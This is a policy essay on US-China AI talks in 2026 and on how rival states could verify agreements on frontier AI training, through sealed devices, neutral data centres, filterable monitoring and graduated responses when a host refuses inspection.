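Experts disagree about whether rival states could rely on verification built into AI hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates of what this would take, ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The range suggests that the experts have different attackers in mind, as well as different views of the engineering.

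### What the United States and China have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold the next round in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) noted that the White House did not define an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

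Describing the agenda on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

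None of these commitments provides for inspections. The one about military decisions would be among the hardest to inspect, since an outsider would have to see how an army gives orders. The talks fall far short of what some researchers want. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the two countries lead a coalition to restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Verification would be central to the agreement because the members would not trust one another.

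American officials show little interest in anything of that kind. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now, according to an essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, which recommends that each country improve AI safety separately, in parallel. That avoids spying by inspectors, but each country would have to take the other's word for what it had done.

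Some American arguments for talking could also make China more suspicious. Former officials cited in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Governments commonly hope to learn such things from talks, but a Chinese security official could reasonably expect Americans to want the same from inspections.

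Neither the United States nor China has an obvious body to send. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both countries the people with authority are not the ones who know how to test advanced models. In the United States, most of the expertise is at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests companies' models by voluntary arrangement and cannot block their release. The NSA has expertise and much more influence, but it is an eavesdropping agency. Specialists from the nuclear weapons laboratories have run secret tests of Anthropic's models since 2024. China has no clearly empowered evaluator. If Washington picked inspectors for their technical skill, many would come from organisations that China has good reason to regard as hostile.

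### Research that both sides could trust

On 24 November 2026, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the two countries could check each other's promises about AI. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure (roughly, people, mathematics and hardware). They give cautious advice on research that both countries could trust, calling for more research and testing, and for researchers to consult public authorities and companies about which arrangements both sides would accept.

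That is well short of a plan for joint laboratories. The paper matters mainly because Chinese and Western scholars endorsed the same account of the problem. It commits neither government, but a negotiator could cite it without seeming to adopt the other side's idea.

In an earlier paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) judge verification to be a relatively suitable subject for rivals to study together. They consider whether joint work would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. Their judgement makes sense, because a better power meter does not make anyone's model more capable, and each side would have to examine the design anyway. The two papers are not independent endorsements, because Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both.

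Testing the equipment would be more delicate than designing it. Each side's best hackers would have to try to break into the device, but a government that knew a secret way into such machines might hide it to use later. A device could then pass every joint test and still be unsafe. Neither side could rule this out, but each could at least test the device privately and withdraw if it found a flaw.

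Scientists have done such work before politicians agreed on a treaty. An international group of experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 nuclear test ban. Daley thinks AI is changing too fast for that timetable and suggests short rounds of tests, which countries could at first run separately or unofficially.

### Whether fear of spying feeds on itself

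In his August 2026 essay, Daley considers a fairly modest agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a certain size before starting it. Both could keep developing AI, and each would get early warning of the other's progress. He acknowledges that a country expecting a permanent advantage from its lead would have no reason to join.

Even if both joined, he argues, the fear of spying could set off a damaging cycle. A country worried about what its rival might infer restricts the data it provides, so the rival is less sure that the country is complying. The rival's politicians and officials, some of whom never liked the agreement, cite this doubt to demand stricter verification. That requires more access, which makes the first country more afraid of spying. Better AI can make the cycle worse because it can extract more secrets from the same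 data.

People can demand stricter verification without new evidence. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how opponents of a test ban argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible. Opponents assumed conditions that made it easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a country that got caught. Daley expects the same arguments about how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly.

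His main remedy is "filterability". Engineers would design the monitoring so that inspectors could get the answer about compliance separately from everything else, and the host could check what the inspectors had collected, kept and disclosed. Experts would first measure how much a system leaks when someone questions it repeatedly or combines its answers with other data. They would also attack it under agreed assumptions and publish their conclusions but not their methods. Opponents would then find it harder to point to a new loophole each time an agreement was close.

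Daley expects these measures to slow the cycle rather than stop it. He cites research that has measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but thinks no one has yet shown that a whole system could withstand a hostile state.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful, and argues that states could verify some important agreements within a few years. They would install simple, single-purpose devices in data centres and set up one data centre, checked by both sides, where computers could process secrets without revealing them. If this worked, a host could withhold nearly all its data without creating doubt, because a pass from a trusted device would show inspectors that it was complying. Work on a pilot system has begun, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a 2026 article by a company that builds such equipment and so has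 a financial interest in the approach succeeding.

The optimists have the better argument about declared data centres. The cycle begins only if protecting secrets makes compliance harder to judge, and a well-designed sealed device protects secrets without doing that. Daley has the better argument about everything else. A device in one data centre cannot show that the country has no undeclared ones, so opponents will always have some doubt to exploit. He is also right that nobody has tested these devices against a determined state.

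But doubt does not always lead to demands for more access. In 1987 the United States dropped its demand to inspect any site it chose once it faced the same inspections at home. A country that must host whatever inspections it demands has a good reason to demand less. This restraint would be weaker if one country had much less to hide than the other.

### What to offer a state that refuses

Suppose a country has declared that one of its data centres only answers customers' requests. Customers send fewer requests at night, but heat readings from a satellite suggest that the building has run at full power around the clock for weeks, as it might during a training run. Inspectors ask to visit. The host refuses, saying that they would spy on military work in the same building and tell their government where to aim its missiles.

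A host that says it fears espionage may be telling the truth. The inspectorate could make a series of offers designed to address the host's stated fears instead of arguing about its motives. Turning down an offer counts against the host only to the extent that compliant states would have accepted it.

**The host can run the check itself.** Its staff film a walk through the building on a route that inspectors choose at the last minute. The staff cover sensitive equipment, count the chips and read the power meters. No foreigner or foreign device enters the building, so the host doesn't have to fear spying by either.

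A compliant state could still refuse, because the film would show the layout to anyone planning an attack, or because some of its chips were smuggled. It might also refuse because it expected nobody to believe the result. In January 2019 Russia displayed a missile that the United States said violated the 1987 treaty. American officials stayed away, arguing that looking at a parked missile could not establish its range.

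The inspectorate's technical staff should decide whether a check like this has answered the question. This one would not, because a film of chips does not show what they are calculating. A violator could safely accept this offer, so accepting it would do little to clear the host.

The two sides could jointly design a sealed device that reruns a sample of the data centre's work and releases only a pass or a fail. The host takes some copies apart to check them before installing the others, and a camera trained on the cables shows inspectors that the host has connected them all. No floor plan or inventory leaves the building, which removes most of the danger that the findings would help an attacker. A host with smuggled chips could also accept the device if it did not report the chips' serial numbers.

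A host could still refuse for two innocent reasons. Its engineers might suspect a hidden circuit that they could not find, and its defence ministry might not let any foreign-designed machine process military work. Exempting military work would satisfy the ministry but give a violator an obvious place to hide a training run.

A joint technical commission, with equal numbers of members from each side, would need to approve the device before any dispute began. Otherwise, the host's refusal to connect it would be weak evidence that the host was hiding something, because a prudent government would not connect a machine its engineers had first seen a week earlier. The commission would also have to judge whether later complaints about the device were reasonable.

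The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests data centres that the parties build and guard together. Inspectors would select records of the host's computations, and the host would send them to such a neutral site in a third country, where computers would rerun the computations. Simple taps on the host's cables would still have to confirm that the records were genuine, but no foreign computer inside the military building would read the host's work.

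The host would, however, have to send its records abroad, and probably its model's weights too. A compliant state might reasonably accept the sealed device but refuse the neutral site, because it would lose sole custody of its most valuable secret. It might also suspect that the third country would give way to pressure from its rival. The inspectorate should let the host choose between the device and the site, and should not treat refusal of the site as proof of bad faith. The joint commission would certify the result, with the third country as a witness.

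A state that refused all of these offers would look more suspicious than one that had refused only a visit, but its refusals might all have the same cause. A state hiding a training run would resist any check of what its chips were calculating, and so would a compliant state whose army used the same chips. A government might also keep refusing in order to win concessions on something else, as Iran seems to have done.

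A violator could use the offers to delay inspection. Daley points out that inspectors who discover a forbidden training run after the model has been trained and copied have provided information but no warning. Large runs take months, so the whole sequence should take no more than a few weeks. The agreement could also require the host to hand over hashes of its records on the day it first refused, so that it could not rewrite them undetected while negotiating.

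Somebody would have to decide on the penalty for a final refusal. The OPCW leaves such decisions to its members. Under its rules, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so an accused state cannot easily block one. The UN Security Council could not judge a dispute between the United States and China, because both have a veto. The 1987 INF Treaty had no independent judge. The United States and Russia argued in a joint commission for years, and in 2019 the United States withdrew.

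An American-Chinese agreement on AI would probably work much the same way. A technical panel could report which offers the host had turned down and whether each would have addressed its stated fear, but the other government would decide what to conclude. Daley recommends agreeing on graduated penalties in advance, starting with extra inspections or a suspension of market access. Without them, the other government's main choices would be to ignore the refusal or abandon the agreement.
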